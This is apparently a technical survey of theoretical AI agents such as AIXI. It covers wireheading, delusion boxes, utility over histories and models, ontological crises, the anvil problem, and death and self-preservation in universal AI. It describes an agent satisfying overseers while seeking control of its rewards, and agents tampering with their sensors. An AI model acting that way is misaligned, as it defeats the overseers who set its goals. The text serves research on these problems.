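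Researchers call this kind of tampering *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centers stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. In other reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly.

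The knowledge-seeking agent shows that a utility function over histories does not have to favor self-deception. But its goal is to learn, not to bring about a particular state of the world, such as a lamp staying lit.

### Better sensors and human supervision

Soares argues that most goals cannot be specified in terms of observations, and that no arrangement of sensors and rewards solves the problem in general. People could hand out the rewards themselves and withhold them whenever they catch the agent tampering, which may work for a while. But once the agent is confident that people control its rewards, its best plan is to keep people satisfied while it looks for a way to take control.

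Designers could also install sensors that are very hard to fool. The agent would then look for the easiest scene to set up that produces the desired readings. Soares compares such scenes to Potemkin villages, the fake settlements that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An agent with a goal about percepts achieves the designers' real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the percepts. To be sure that it is, the designers would have to think of every alternative.

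Soares's example of an unexpected alternative comes from a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that oscillates. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

The argument is weaker for an agent with few options, such as a chess program that can only make legal moves and so has to win the game to get the reward for winning. The argument is strongest for agents like AIXI, which consider every computable environment, including those in which some series of actions gives them control of the reward.

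### Utilities over whole histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed *observation-utility agents*, which compute their own utility from the history of actions and observations instead of receiving a reward. If $U$ is the utility function and $m$ is the last cycle, such an agent maximizes the expected value of

$$U(a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_m o_m)$$

This agent has no reward signal to seize, but someone must supply a function that scores every possible history. If the designers are unsure which function they want, Dewey proposes giving the agent a pool of candidate functions. The agent then learns from its observations how much weight to give each one.

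In the lamp room, we can write a suitable function in three lines:

| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| press the switch, see 1 | 1 |
| press the switch, see 0 | 0 |
| place the photo, see 1 | 0 |

Pressing the switch now has an expected utility of 0.9 and placing the photo has 0, so the agent presses the switch. The table works without mentioning a lamp because the history includes the agent's actions, which show why the percept was 1. A function of observations alone would have to give the first and third rows the same score.

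The same trick works for other goals about the world. Let $z$ be a complete course of events in the world, and let $u(z)$ be its utility. Define the utility of a history $h$ as the average of $u$ over the courses of events that might lie behind it:

$$U(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, u(z)$$

Suppose that the agent affects the world only through the actions recorded in $h$. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_h P^{\pi}(h)\, U(h) = \sum_z P^{\pi}(z)\, u(z)$$

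The left side is the policy's expected utility for an agent that scores histories, and the right side is its expected utility for an agent that scores worlds. The two sides are equal, so the two agents rank all policies the same way if they have the same beliefs.

This suggests a reply to Soares, much like one that a reader of his paper made. The agent has to base its decisions on its percepts, so its values may as well be a function of them, and if it takes over its own sensors, somebody chose the wrong function. Soares answered that finding the right function is most of the problem. If the goal is to make diamond, the function would have to infer the probable state of the outside world from the observations, then calculate how much diamond that world contains. He thought that anything able to do this would already be most of a generally intelligent agent.

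The formula for $U(h)$ supports his answer, because it contains $P(z \mid h)$, a full set of beliefs about the world. Our table could leave those beliefs out only because the room is so simple. Even with two actions and two percepts, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps, and the right score for each depends on facts about the room, such as whether the bulb can burn out or someone else can take the photo down. So a utility function over histories can express a goal about the world, but in any realistic case it does so by containing a model of the world.

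We can also make the reply trivially true. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to the histories in which every action is the one that policy would take, and 0 to all others. An agent that maximizes this utility follows the policy exactly. But the utility function contains the whole policy, so we can't write it down until we have solved the design problem.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out the mathematics of an AIXI that can have almost any utility function over histories. They remove the reward from the percept and require the utility function to be continuous. Roughly, this means that histories with a long enough shared beginning have nearly equal utilities. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent scores 0 if it never takes a certain action and $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes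 it at time $t$, so it can always score higher by waiting one more step before acting.

They also have to score histories that stop, because AIXI's semimeasures allow the percepts to end. One option is to give each finite history its own utility. Another is to score it as if the worst possible continuation had followed. Neither fits a goal about the lamp very naturally, since the history is the same whether the lamp stays on or goes out after the agent's last percept.

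### Scoring a learned model

If the utility function has to contain a model of the world, the agent might as well learn that model and apply the utility function to it directly. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed this in two steps. First, the agent finds the program $q$ that best explains its history, weighing how well $q$ predicts the observations against how long $q$ is. This program may include chance events and has internal states, such as whether a simulated lamp is lit. Second, the agent scores the possible histories $z$ of those internal states and averages the scores:

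$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

This formula replaces the supplied beliefs in the earlier one with a learned model. The agent begins without a model, so Hibbard gives it a training period in which a different utility function motivates it to learn one.

He gives two examples with a simple delusion box. In one, a hidden bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value. The agent sees the bit at each step unless it chooses to overwrite its observation, and it scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the bit's next value. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. Always overwriting the observation would leave it guessing at random, for an average of 0.5, so the agent chooses not to overwrite.

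In the other example, the agent has to guess a hidden bit that it can only infer from two others. The environment's pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so this agent must also keep watching. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove a general result, and that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment would gain nothing from further observation. Such an agent has no reason to use or avoid the delusion box. For example, an agent that wants the lamp lit, and is sure that it will stay lit, loses nothing by covering its camera.

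Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that even a utility function over whole histories takes in only what the agent can see. He proposes a version of AIXI that looks past the input. A simple way to do this, ignoring chance, is to let the utility function inspect each program. The agent then picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, U(q, h_q^{\pi})$$

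where the sum covers the programs that fit the actual history, and $h_q^{\pi}$ is the full history that results when $\pi$ interacts with $q$. Unlike AIXI, this agent can score a program with a lit lamp differently from one with a dark lamp behind a photo, even if both print the same percepts.

A utility function over world states can still encourage wireheading if it depends on what the agent perceives, because a camera reading of 1 is also a fact about the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, divide each state into an inner state, such as the lamp, and a delusion that distorts what the agent perceives, such as the photo. A utility function that depends only on the inner state gives the agent no incentive to deceive itself. They also define a utility function equal to the reward after distortion. This function is also defined over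 full states, but it assigns its highest values to states in which the delusion fixes the reward at 1.

The agent must also judge the future by its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes a "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. If it can rewrite that function, it gains by choosing one that is always satisfied. An agent that judges the future by its current function has no reason to do this, because a later self that is content with a dark lamp would leave the lamp dark. Hibbard proves that his agents will keep their utility functions, assuming that the environment cannot read or change their programs and that they modify themselves only for a strict improvement.

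The hardest requirement of model-based utility is that designers must write the utility function before they know what the learned model will look like. In Hibbard's proposal, they write specifications, which might include text, images or recordings, and the agent matches these to structures in its model. For example, an agent meant to keep John Smith healthy has to find both John Smith and his health in its model. A specification may match nothing or several things. Hibbard leaves the matching to other algorithms and accepts that the approach cannot work if the designers know nothing about the environment. Even a match helps only if the model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

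### Finding the diamond

Soares chose diamond as his example because it has a clear physical definition, and carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors seem easy to count. Values such as human flourishing raise hard philosophical questions about what to measure. The diamond maximizer therefore separates ontology identification from the problem of deciding what we want.

Counting the diamond in the agent's model is still difficult, because the model is a program that the agent found by searching for good predictions. The program might store a list of particle positions, the values of fields on a grid, or a representation no physicist has thought of. The designers need a procedure that can take any such program and return an amount of diamond.

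Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of our world has parts that correspond roughly to atoms. Similarly, a model that describes the world in terms of atoms has parts that correspond to water, although no single atom is wet. But the correspondence may be complicated and full of edge cases. In a quantum model, for example, there may be no sharp line between two carbon atoms that share a bond and two that are just close together. A mistake about such cases could be serious, because a maximizer would look for whatever scores highest, including arrangements that the procedure wrongly counts as diamond.

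The model may also leave some diamonds out. Like a predictive state representation, a program chosen for its predictions can drop differences that no test would detect. If nobody will ever dig into a mountain, the model may not specify what is inside it, in which case the procedure will find no diamonds there.

There is some reason to expect the agent's model to contain the necessary information when that information affects the percepts. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep succeeding when the workings of parts of their environment change. If we know such an agent's utility function, we can work out a causal model of its environment from its behavior. If the agent is perfectly successful, we can recover exactly which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, for everything that influences its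 utility. The lamp and the photo both influence the percept, so even an agent that wants only the percept would need a model of both to keep succeeding through such changes. But this theorem, like the earlier ones about agents with long-range goals, does not give a way to find the lamp or the photo inside the agent's model.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

Even if designers manage to attach a goal to an agent's model, the agent may later find a better model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

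De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids the problem, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same no matter how its view of the world changes. This is an advantage of goals about percepts. He still finds them unsatisfactory, since a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the agent's builders want to see.

His method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each percept in each state. The old model has the matrices $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new one has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$. Both models have the same actions and percepts.

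We look for a table of probabilities $\phi$ that translates each new state into old states. A new state $j$ then gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U_0(i)$$

We also need a translation $\psi$ in the other direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The old model should be replaceable in the same way, and the two models should agree about percepts. De Blanc's criterion is therefore to choose $\phi$ and $\psi$ to make this total as small as possible:

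$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they are identical.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five. His program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. The best result of ten runs was roughly this:

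| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as we would hope, so the agent should stand at the right end. The last column shows the same translation for a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left. The new second cell gets the full score and the middle cell gets half.

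The models don't match perfectly. If the agent moves left from cell 5, the right end of the new corridor, the new model predicts cell 4 with certainty. To predict the same move with the old model, we translate cell 5 into old cell 4, move left to old cell 3, and translate back. This gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.715, and cell 3 most of the rest. The search balances many small errors of this kind.

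De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or new sensors. The method is also limited because it can find a lamp only by the difference the lamp makes to what the agent perceives. Suppose that the photo is glued over the camera and a sealed lamp behind it is permanently on or permanently off. Swapping "on" and "off" in the old model changes none of its transitions or percepts, so two opposite translations get the same score.

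People who learn independently often arrive at similar concepts, which is a broader reason for hope. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries to explain this similarity by defining concepts mathematically in terms of an agent's record of its experience. If good concepts are also easy to align between minds, an agent's model may well contain something close to our concept of diamond. But the paper stresses that concepts split, merge and change their boundaries as explanations improve, so a concept that matches ours now might not match later.

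Other approaches change what the utility function is defined over, for instance by assigning values to computations or by not using complete descriptions of the world.

Translation may also be the wrong aim in some cases. London and Mohseni (2025) find that, in the settings they study, agents that refine their values do better than agents that maximize a fixed utility function, both individually and as a group. They point out that the best arguments for maximizing expected utility assume that the agent's values are already stable. An agent that discovers a fifth cell has found a distinction its designers never considered. De Blanc's method gives the middle cell a score of one half because the two models fit together best that way, but the designers might have wanted something else if they had known about the cell.

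## What goes wrong when AIXI is part of the world it predicts?

Suppose engineers put a computer running something like AIXI inside a robot. Heat can corrupt the computer's memory, a magnet can disturb its circuits, and a falling anvil can crush it. AIXI's formula does not account for such events because it assumes a Cartesian boundary between the agent and its environment. Some of the failures that critics describe follow directly from the definitions, while others rest on informal arguments about which programs are short.

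### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head because it cannot understand what the anvil would do to it. Rob Bensinger develops the argument in *The Problem with AIXI*. His central claim is that AIXI has no hypothesis in which damage to its hardware changes its future choices.

By definition, AIXI's hypotheses predict only percepts, and its formula picks the best action in every imagined future cycle. AIXI therefore plans as if it will always remember its history correctly and choose well. None of its hypotheses can contradict this, because none describes how AIXI chooses.

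Some of AIXI's programs may simulate the whole robot, including its computer. In each cycle, such a program still has to read an action from its input and set the simulated motors to match, regardless of what the simulated computer has just calculated. Even if a laser cuts the simulated computer in half, the program still receives the next action.

For example, suppose a coin worth 1 point lies next to a magnet. The magnet causes a fault in the robot's computer, which makes the robot pick the worse of two actions in each of the next ten cycles. The better action always earns 1 point and the worse one earns 0. AIXI knows all these payoffs.

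| Plan | Reward AIXI expects | Reward it gets |
|---|---|---|
| take the coin | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 |
| stay away | 10 | 10 |

AIXI takes the coin, and experience doesn't correct the mistake. Afterwards, its history contains ten bad actions, each followed by the reward of 0 that its model of the environment predicts for that action. Its hypotheses never predict actions, so its choices don't make any of them less probable. A longer program, in which the magnet makes every action worthless for ten cycles, would keep AIXI away from the coin. But both programs fit the history perfectly, so the longer one doesn't become more probable relative to the shorter one.

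The anvil is harder to analyze because it ends the agent's experience altogether. Bensinger doesn't claim to know what AIXI would expect to happen next. It might expect to keep seeing the laboratory or, if its camera lens had often been dirty, to see more clearly once the camera was out of the way.

### Patches for the anvil problem

In Bensinger's dialogue, a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia proposes several repairs. The first is a scanner that reports the states of the computer's transistors as part of AIXI's percepts, so that AIXI would learn how its hardware works. Bensinger answers that AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that its future actions will come from an undamaged memory. In the magnet example, a scanner would show the fault in the circuits, but AIXI would have no way to connect that fault to its own later choices.

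Xia then suggests training the robot by having a person press a button to lower its reward whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. AIXI is extremely good at prediction, so after punishments for eight kinds of danger it should expect one for a ninth. It may not need to understand death if it learns to avoid whatever would kill it.

Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict when the button is pressed, not what is dangerous. If a threat is so unusual that the programmers would overlook it, AIXI will expect no punishment. It may also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and try jumping off the cliff when nobody is there. And small punishments near the edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. To outweigh that possibility, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and then avoiding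 it might dominate everything AIXI does.

These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't prove that training must fail. Some readers replied that people depend on similar training. Pain is an imperfect guide to danger, and small children survive partly because their parents watch them. Training could also keep AIXI away from the magnet if the trainers already knew what the magnet does.

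Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it will expect to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger objects that this false belief would have to be frightening enough that AIXI never tests it, and that a belief that strong could distort its other beliefs.

The last repairs give AIXI a way to represent death directly. We could let its programs print a third symbol, 2, besides 0 and 1. This isn't enough by itself, because AIXI would treat 2 as just another percept and expect more percepts to follow. We could then delete every program that prints anything except 2 after its first 2. A simpler repair is to add programs that halt.

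Bensinger accepts that these changes are easy to write down. He objects that AIXI would still almost never expect death, because a program that reproduces the history and then stops is longer than some program that reproduces it and carries on. Xia points out that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor would expect 2 and then an endless run of zeros. Bensinger replies that a robot's experience before it reaches a cliff is a complicated record in which every run of bad percepts has so far ended, rather than a countdown like this one.

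Whether stopping takes extra code depends on how the program is written. Suppose a program simulates the room, searches it for a working camera in every cycle, and prints what the camera records. After the anvil falls, the search finds no working camera and the program prints nothing more, although it contains no special rule about death. A program that always reads the same location in the simulation would instead keep printing whatever it finds there. Bensinger does not prove that programs that read a fixed location outweigh those that search for a camera.

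One reader also noted that ordinary AIXI already considers histories that end, since some of its programs run forever in silence.

### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, turns the missing probability of a semimeasure into a definition of death. If the history is $h$ and the agent takes action $a$, the probability of death in environment $\nu$ is

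$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)$$

where the sum covers every percept that might come next. An agent in AIXI's framework needs a percept before it can take its next action, so when no percept arrives, it never acts again.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues add a "death percept" to the environment, which arrives with probability $L_\nu(ha)$, carries a reward of 0, and then repeats forever. They prove that every policy has the same value in this environment as in the original one, because the new percept adds only zeros to the sum of rewards. So AIXI behaves as if death were worth 0, even though nobody assigned death that value or gave AIXI an explicit concept of death.

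As a result, an agent's attitude to death can depend on how its designers choose to number the rewards. Suppose that an agent can live for five more cycles with a reward of 0.6 in each, or jump off a cliff and die at once. Now subtract 1 from every reward:

| Choice | Total with the original rewards | Total after subtracting 1 from each reward |
|---|---|---|
| live for five cycles | 3.0 | −2.0 |
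| jump | 0 | 0 |

The agent lives in the first case and jumps in the second. If the percepts never stopped, subtracting 1 from each reward would lower the total of every plan by the same amount and change no decisions. But an agent that dies receives no more rewards, so the subtraction leaves the value of death at 0.

Martin and colleagues prove two general versions of this result. If no reward is negative and the agent has some option with a positive value, it will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Both theorems apply to an agent that already knows the true environment. AIXI has to learn about its environment, so the theorems don't show that it would recognize a falling anvil as fatal.

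They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, because an agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of growing more powerful. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

### Why survival makes AIXI more confident

AIXI also has to estimate its chance of dying, and it can learn only from histories in which it has survived. Suppose it considers itself equally likely to be in either of two rooms. The rooms are identical except that one is safe and the other kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After it survives $n$ steps, its odds that the room is dangerous have fallen from 1 to $0.9^n$.

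| Steps survived | Probability that the room is dangerous | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

These figures come from applying Bayes's rule correctly. But if the room is dangerous, the true chance of dying remains 10% at every step, and only the agent's own death could correct its estimate.

Martin and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Any risky environment has a safe version, which spreads the missing probability over the possible percepts in proportion to their existing probabilities. While AIXI survives in the risky environment, the ratio of its belief in that environment to its belief in the safe version never rises, and the ratio falls each time AIXI survives a real risk. Martin and colleagues also prove that if the real environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of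 its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero as its history grows. An agent that faces a constant 10% risk at each step will probably die long before its estimate nears zero, so the theorem describes the beliefs of increasingly rare survivors.

AIXI may still believe that actions it doesn't take would kill it. For example, it might have a choice between staying on a path, which is always safe, and jumping off a cliff, which is always fatal. If it believes the cliff is dangerous, it stays on the path. On the path, the real environment and its safe version give identical percepts, so AIXI gets no evidence against the danger. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it would survive every action.

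This work shows that the dialogue overstates its case in claiming that AIXI, by definition, can't conclude that it will die. A missing percept is a possible outcome in AIXI's framework, and AIXI can act to avoid it. But the theorems don't establish that AIXI will expect an anvil to cause a missing percept. They also don't apply to the magnet, which changes the agent's choices without stopping its percepts.

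### Other readings of the missing probability

A program may stop producing output because it represents a world in which the agent dies, or because it fails to predict anything. AIXI cannot filter out the second kind, since no algorithm can determine which programs will keep making predictions. In their work on AIXI with general utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter compare three ways to interpret the probability that these programs leave unassigned.

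We can read the missing probability literally, as the chance that the history ends, or as a defect in the predictor. We can repair the defect by ignoring silent programs and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, but the agent then gives death no probability.

Wyeth and Hutter's own proposal is to treat the gap as total ignorance about what comes next. The missing probability could then belong to any of the possible continuations, in any proportions. This gives a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single one. The agent can rank policies by their lowest expected utility across the set. For AIXI's semimeasures, this lowest value equals a *Choquet integral*, which generalizes expected value to cases where the probabilities of separate outcomes need not sum to the probability that one of them happens.

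Their example shows how the readings differ. In each cycle, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a one-half chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$, so later rewards count for less.

| Reading of the missing probability | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
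|---|---|---|
| the agent dies | 1 | 2/3 |
| total ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| a defect, repaired by rescaling | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the risky policy receives its reward in cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is the sum of $2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t}$ over all cycles, or 2/3. In the second row, the agent assumes that whenever the predictions run out, it will get a reward of 1 from that cycle on, because 1 is the smallest this environment allows. This adds another 2/3 to the value. In the third row, the agent expects a reward of 2 in every cycle.

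Wyeth and Hutter calculate the first row and point out that the worst-case value of the risky policy must be higher than 2/3. The other figures follow from the definitions. All three agents start with the same semimeasure, but the agent in the first row plays safe and the other two take the risk. If the lowest possible reward were 0, the worst continuation would have the same value as death, so the first two readings would always agree.

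Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They are also careful about their own alternative, the worst-case rule, since ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The rule is mathematically convenient because, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below. But that convenience isn't evidence about what happens when the robot's computer breaks.

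### Learning about a body by watching it

A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* reported discussing the anvil problem with Hutter, who thought it would not matter in practice. In the commenter's summary, an agent can model itself by using its own camera to watch itself act, as a person can see their own hand while writing. AIXI would find regularities in what it sees, including facts about its own hardware.

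This is a reasonable account of how AIXI could learn about most of its body. If its arm moves whenever it sends a certain action, and stops moving after a cable comes loose, a short program can explain both facts. AIXI would then expect a broken arm to be useless and would have a reason to protect its arm. Another reader imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. Each time it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act there. After several losses, it might well expect the destruction of the last machine to leave it unable to see or act anywhere.

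The commenter allowed for one exception, the part of the hardware that produces and stores the actions, which is the part the magnet disturbs. AIXI can watch its arm make ten poor moves, but its hypotheses don't have to explain those moves because they treat them as inputs to the environment.

A person can also learn about brain damage or poison from what happens to other people. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't generalize in this way. It could watch an anvil destroy an identical robot and predict accurately that the robot will never move again. To apply the lesson to itself, it would need a hypothesis in which its own decisions come from the same kind of machine. It might still learn that its percepts resemble the other robot's and guess that an anvil would spoil its own percepts too, but it would keep its assumption about its future decisions.

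### A world too large for AIXI*tl* to consider

An argument about real machines needs a bounded version of AIXI. Soares considers a predictor that uses only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle, and he names AIXI*tl* as an example. The predictor needs more than $t$ steps per cycle to compare so many programs, so any world that computes the predictor also takes more than $t$ steps per cycle. The predictor has excluded all such worlds, so it gives zero probability to its own existence.

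If each hypothesis is limited to 20 bits and 1,000 steps per cycle, for instance, AIXI*tl* would need about a billion steps per cycle. A simulation of the room that included the computer would need at least that many, about a million times more than any hypothesis may use. Raising the limits doesn't help, because the computation AIXI*tl* needs grows with them.

The argument proves that such a predictor excludes any step-by-step simulation of a world that contains it. But the predictor might still predict well. As Xia says in the dialogue, a brain can think about a galaxy without computing every star, and a short program can describe the behavior of a much larger one in general terms. The argument also applies only loosely to Hutter's AIXI*tl*, which selects among bounded programs that choose actions and come with a proof that they don't overestimate their own future reward. One of those programs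 could, in principle, reason about worlds too large for it to simulate.

Without the limits, AIXI still isn't one of its own hypotheses, because exact AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. Wyeth and Hutter point out that variants of AIXI that also predict their own actions would have to predict a process that none of their hypotheses describes.

### When thinking has physical effects

In AIXI's framework, thinking uses no resources and affects the environment only through the chosen action. Soares describes a game where this matters, the *Heating Up game*. An agent faces a box that contains ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can force the box open and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation. The box has a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

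| What the agent does | Reward if it stays cool | Reward if it overheats |
|---|---|---|
| takes one prize | 1 | 0 |
| opens the box by force | 10 | 0 |

Two agents can take the same action and get different rewards. One follows a simple rule, stays cool and takes a prize from a box. The other heats up as it searches through billions of programs, then decides to take a prize and finds the box destroyed. Both agents have the same history and latest action, so no environment in AIXI's sense can represent this game. The same limitation applies to the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores agents by the rewards they would earn across all such environments.

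This proves a limit of the framework, but not that every agent designed within it must lose. If AIXI*tl* played repeatedly on a computer that always overheated, it would see the prizes vanish whatever it did. It could learn to predict this perfectly and would conclude that the box is worthless, but it could not consider that it might have won a prize by thinking less.

We could try to repair this by letting the agent choose how long to think. The agent could then learn that long calculations lead to empty boxes. However, making that choice also takes computation, which produces heat. Soares notes that whether an agent could open the box without overheating depends on its hardware. To answer that, we would first have to find the agent in its environment and then decide what it *could* have done.

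Soares has also described a version with two players. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If the agent exploits a cooperative opponent, it gets 3 and the opponent gets 0, but finding the exploit takes a long calculation. If the opponent defects, both get 1. The opponent measures the agent's temperature and defects only if it rises. An agent that stays cool and cooperates gets 2 points. AIXI*tl* gets 1, because it runs its enormous search in every cycle, which raises its temperature and makes the opponent defect.

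A critic replied that people can't stop their brains from producing heat either. This is a fair point about how to judge AIXI*tl* as a machine. It is a weaker objection to Soares's claim that AIXI is not a complete ideal of intelligence, since an ideal agent should be able to do some things that people can't.

### A game that requires self-modification

In another of Soares's games, the agent has to change its own program. The game has a small simulated world with two squares. A robot on the left square carries cargo worth $1, and its opponent on the right square carries cargo worth $100. After five steps, the robot's score is the total value of everything held by robots on the left square.

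The opponent is willing to trade its cargo for the robot's, but it needs a guarantee. It can't simulate the robot's whole program, so it inspects the first eight sections of the robot's memory. It drops its own cargo only if those sections contain a short, fixed set of instructions that will plainly make the robot drop its cargo at the next step. A simple program written for this game moves to the right, writes the instructions into those sections, makes the trade and returns with the $100.

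AIXI*tl* can never do this if its only output is the robot's next physical action, because that output doesn't control the program in the robot's memory. However many times it plays, its own code stays where the opponent wants to see the fixed instructions. This failure follows from the rules of the game and how AIXI*tl* is connected to the robot. Since a tiny program wins the game, the failure is also a counterexample to any claim that AIXI*tl*, once it is part of the world, still outperforms every program within its limits on length and time.

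Any agent will do badly in a world designed to punish it. Soares argues that the opponent in this game doesn't single out AIXI*tl*, even though it inspects source code, because it would trade with any robot that gave the guarantee. An intelligent agent that could read the opponent's program should be able to work out that the opponent requires the guarantee.

We could instead connect AIXI*tl*'s output to the robot's program memory. But after its first action, the robot might no longer be running AIXI*tl*, and Hutter's guarantees would not apply to whatever replaced it. One reader proposed a safer arrangement: AIXI*tl* writes a temporary program, the robot runs it, and the machine then restores AIXI*tl* from a backup. To AIXI*tl*, each temporary program is an ordinary action and its result is an ordinary percept, so AIXI*tl* could learn to write the instructions the opponent requires. It would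 still not know that the backup contains the program making its decisions, and it would have no special reason to protect the backup from an opponent who wanted to erase it.

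## Can a perception-based agent be given a model of itself?

AIXI takes the coin beside the magnet because its hypotheses treat its actions as inputs and never predict them. One fix is to have the hypotheses predict actions too. The agent's beliefs are still about a sequence of actions and percepts, but they now include predictions of its own behavior.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version of this repair, joint AIXI. They write the history as one string, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, and apply Solomonoff's mixture to all of it, so each hypothesis $\nu_i$ gives probabilities for the next action as well as the next percept. If the history is $h$ and the agent considers action $a$, the mixture predicts the next percept $e$ with probability

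$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

The weight $w_i(ha)$ depends on the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the agent's actions, including the one under consideration. A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it predicts what the agent does. In AIXI, only percepts can change the weights.

For example, a robot might consider two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, a careful builder installed a working lamp and programmed a robot that presses the switch 80% of the time. In the second, a careless builder installed a broken lamp and programmed a robot that presses the switch 20% of the time. Lighting the lamp earns a reward of 1, and leaving the switch alone earns 0.6 for certain.

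| Agent | Chance that the lamp works, if the agent presses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.5 | leave the switch alone |
| joint AIXI | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 | press |

Joint AIXI presses because pressing would be evidence that the lamp works, even though pressing does nothing to repair the lamp. This reasoning is a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it indicates.

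The positive result comes from hypotheses in which one process produces both the robot and the room. Wyeth and Hutter show that if every hypothesis instead pairs a policy with an independent environment, the percept predictions match AIXI's up to a constant factor.

Joint AIXI can learn that the magnet makes the robot choose badly, since ten bad actions in a row favor any hypothesis that predicted them. But it still takes the coin because, like AIXI, it plans as if it will always choose well. It uses each hypothesis's predictions of its actions only to weigh the hypotheses.

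### An environment that copies the action

Solomonoff's convergence guarantee requires the sequence to come from one of the hypotheses. Joint AIXI, like AIXI, lies outside its own hypotheses, so its actions don't meet this condition. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

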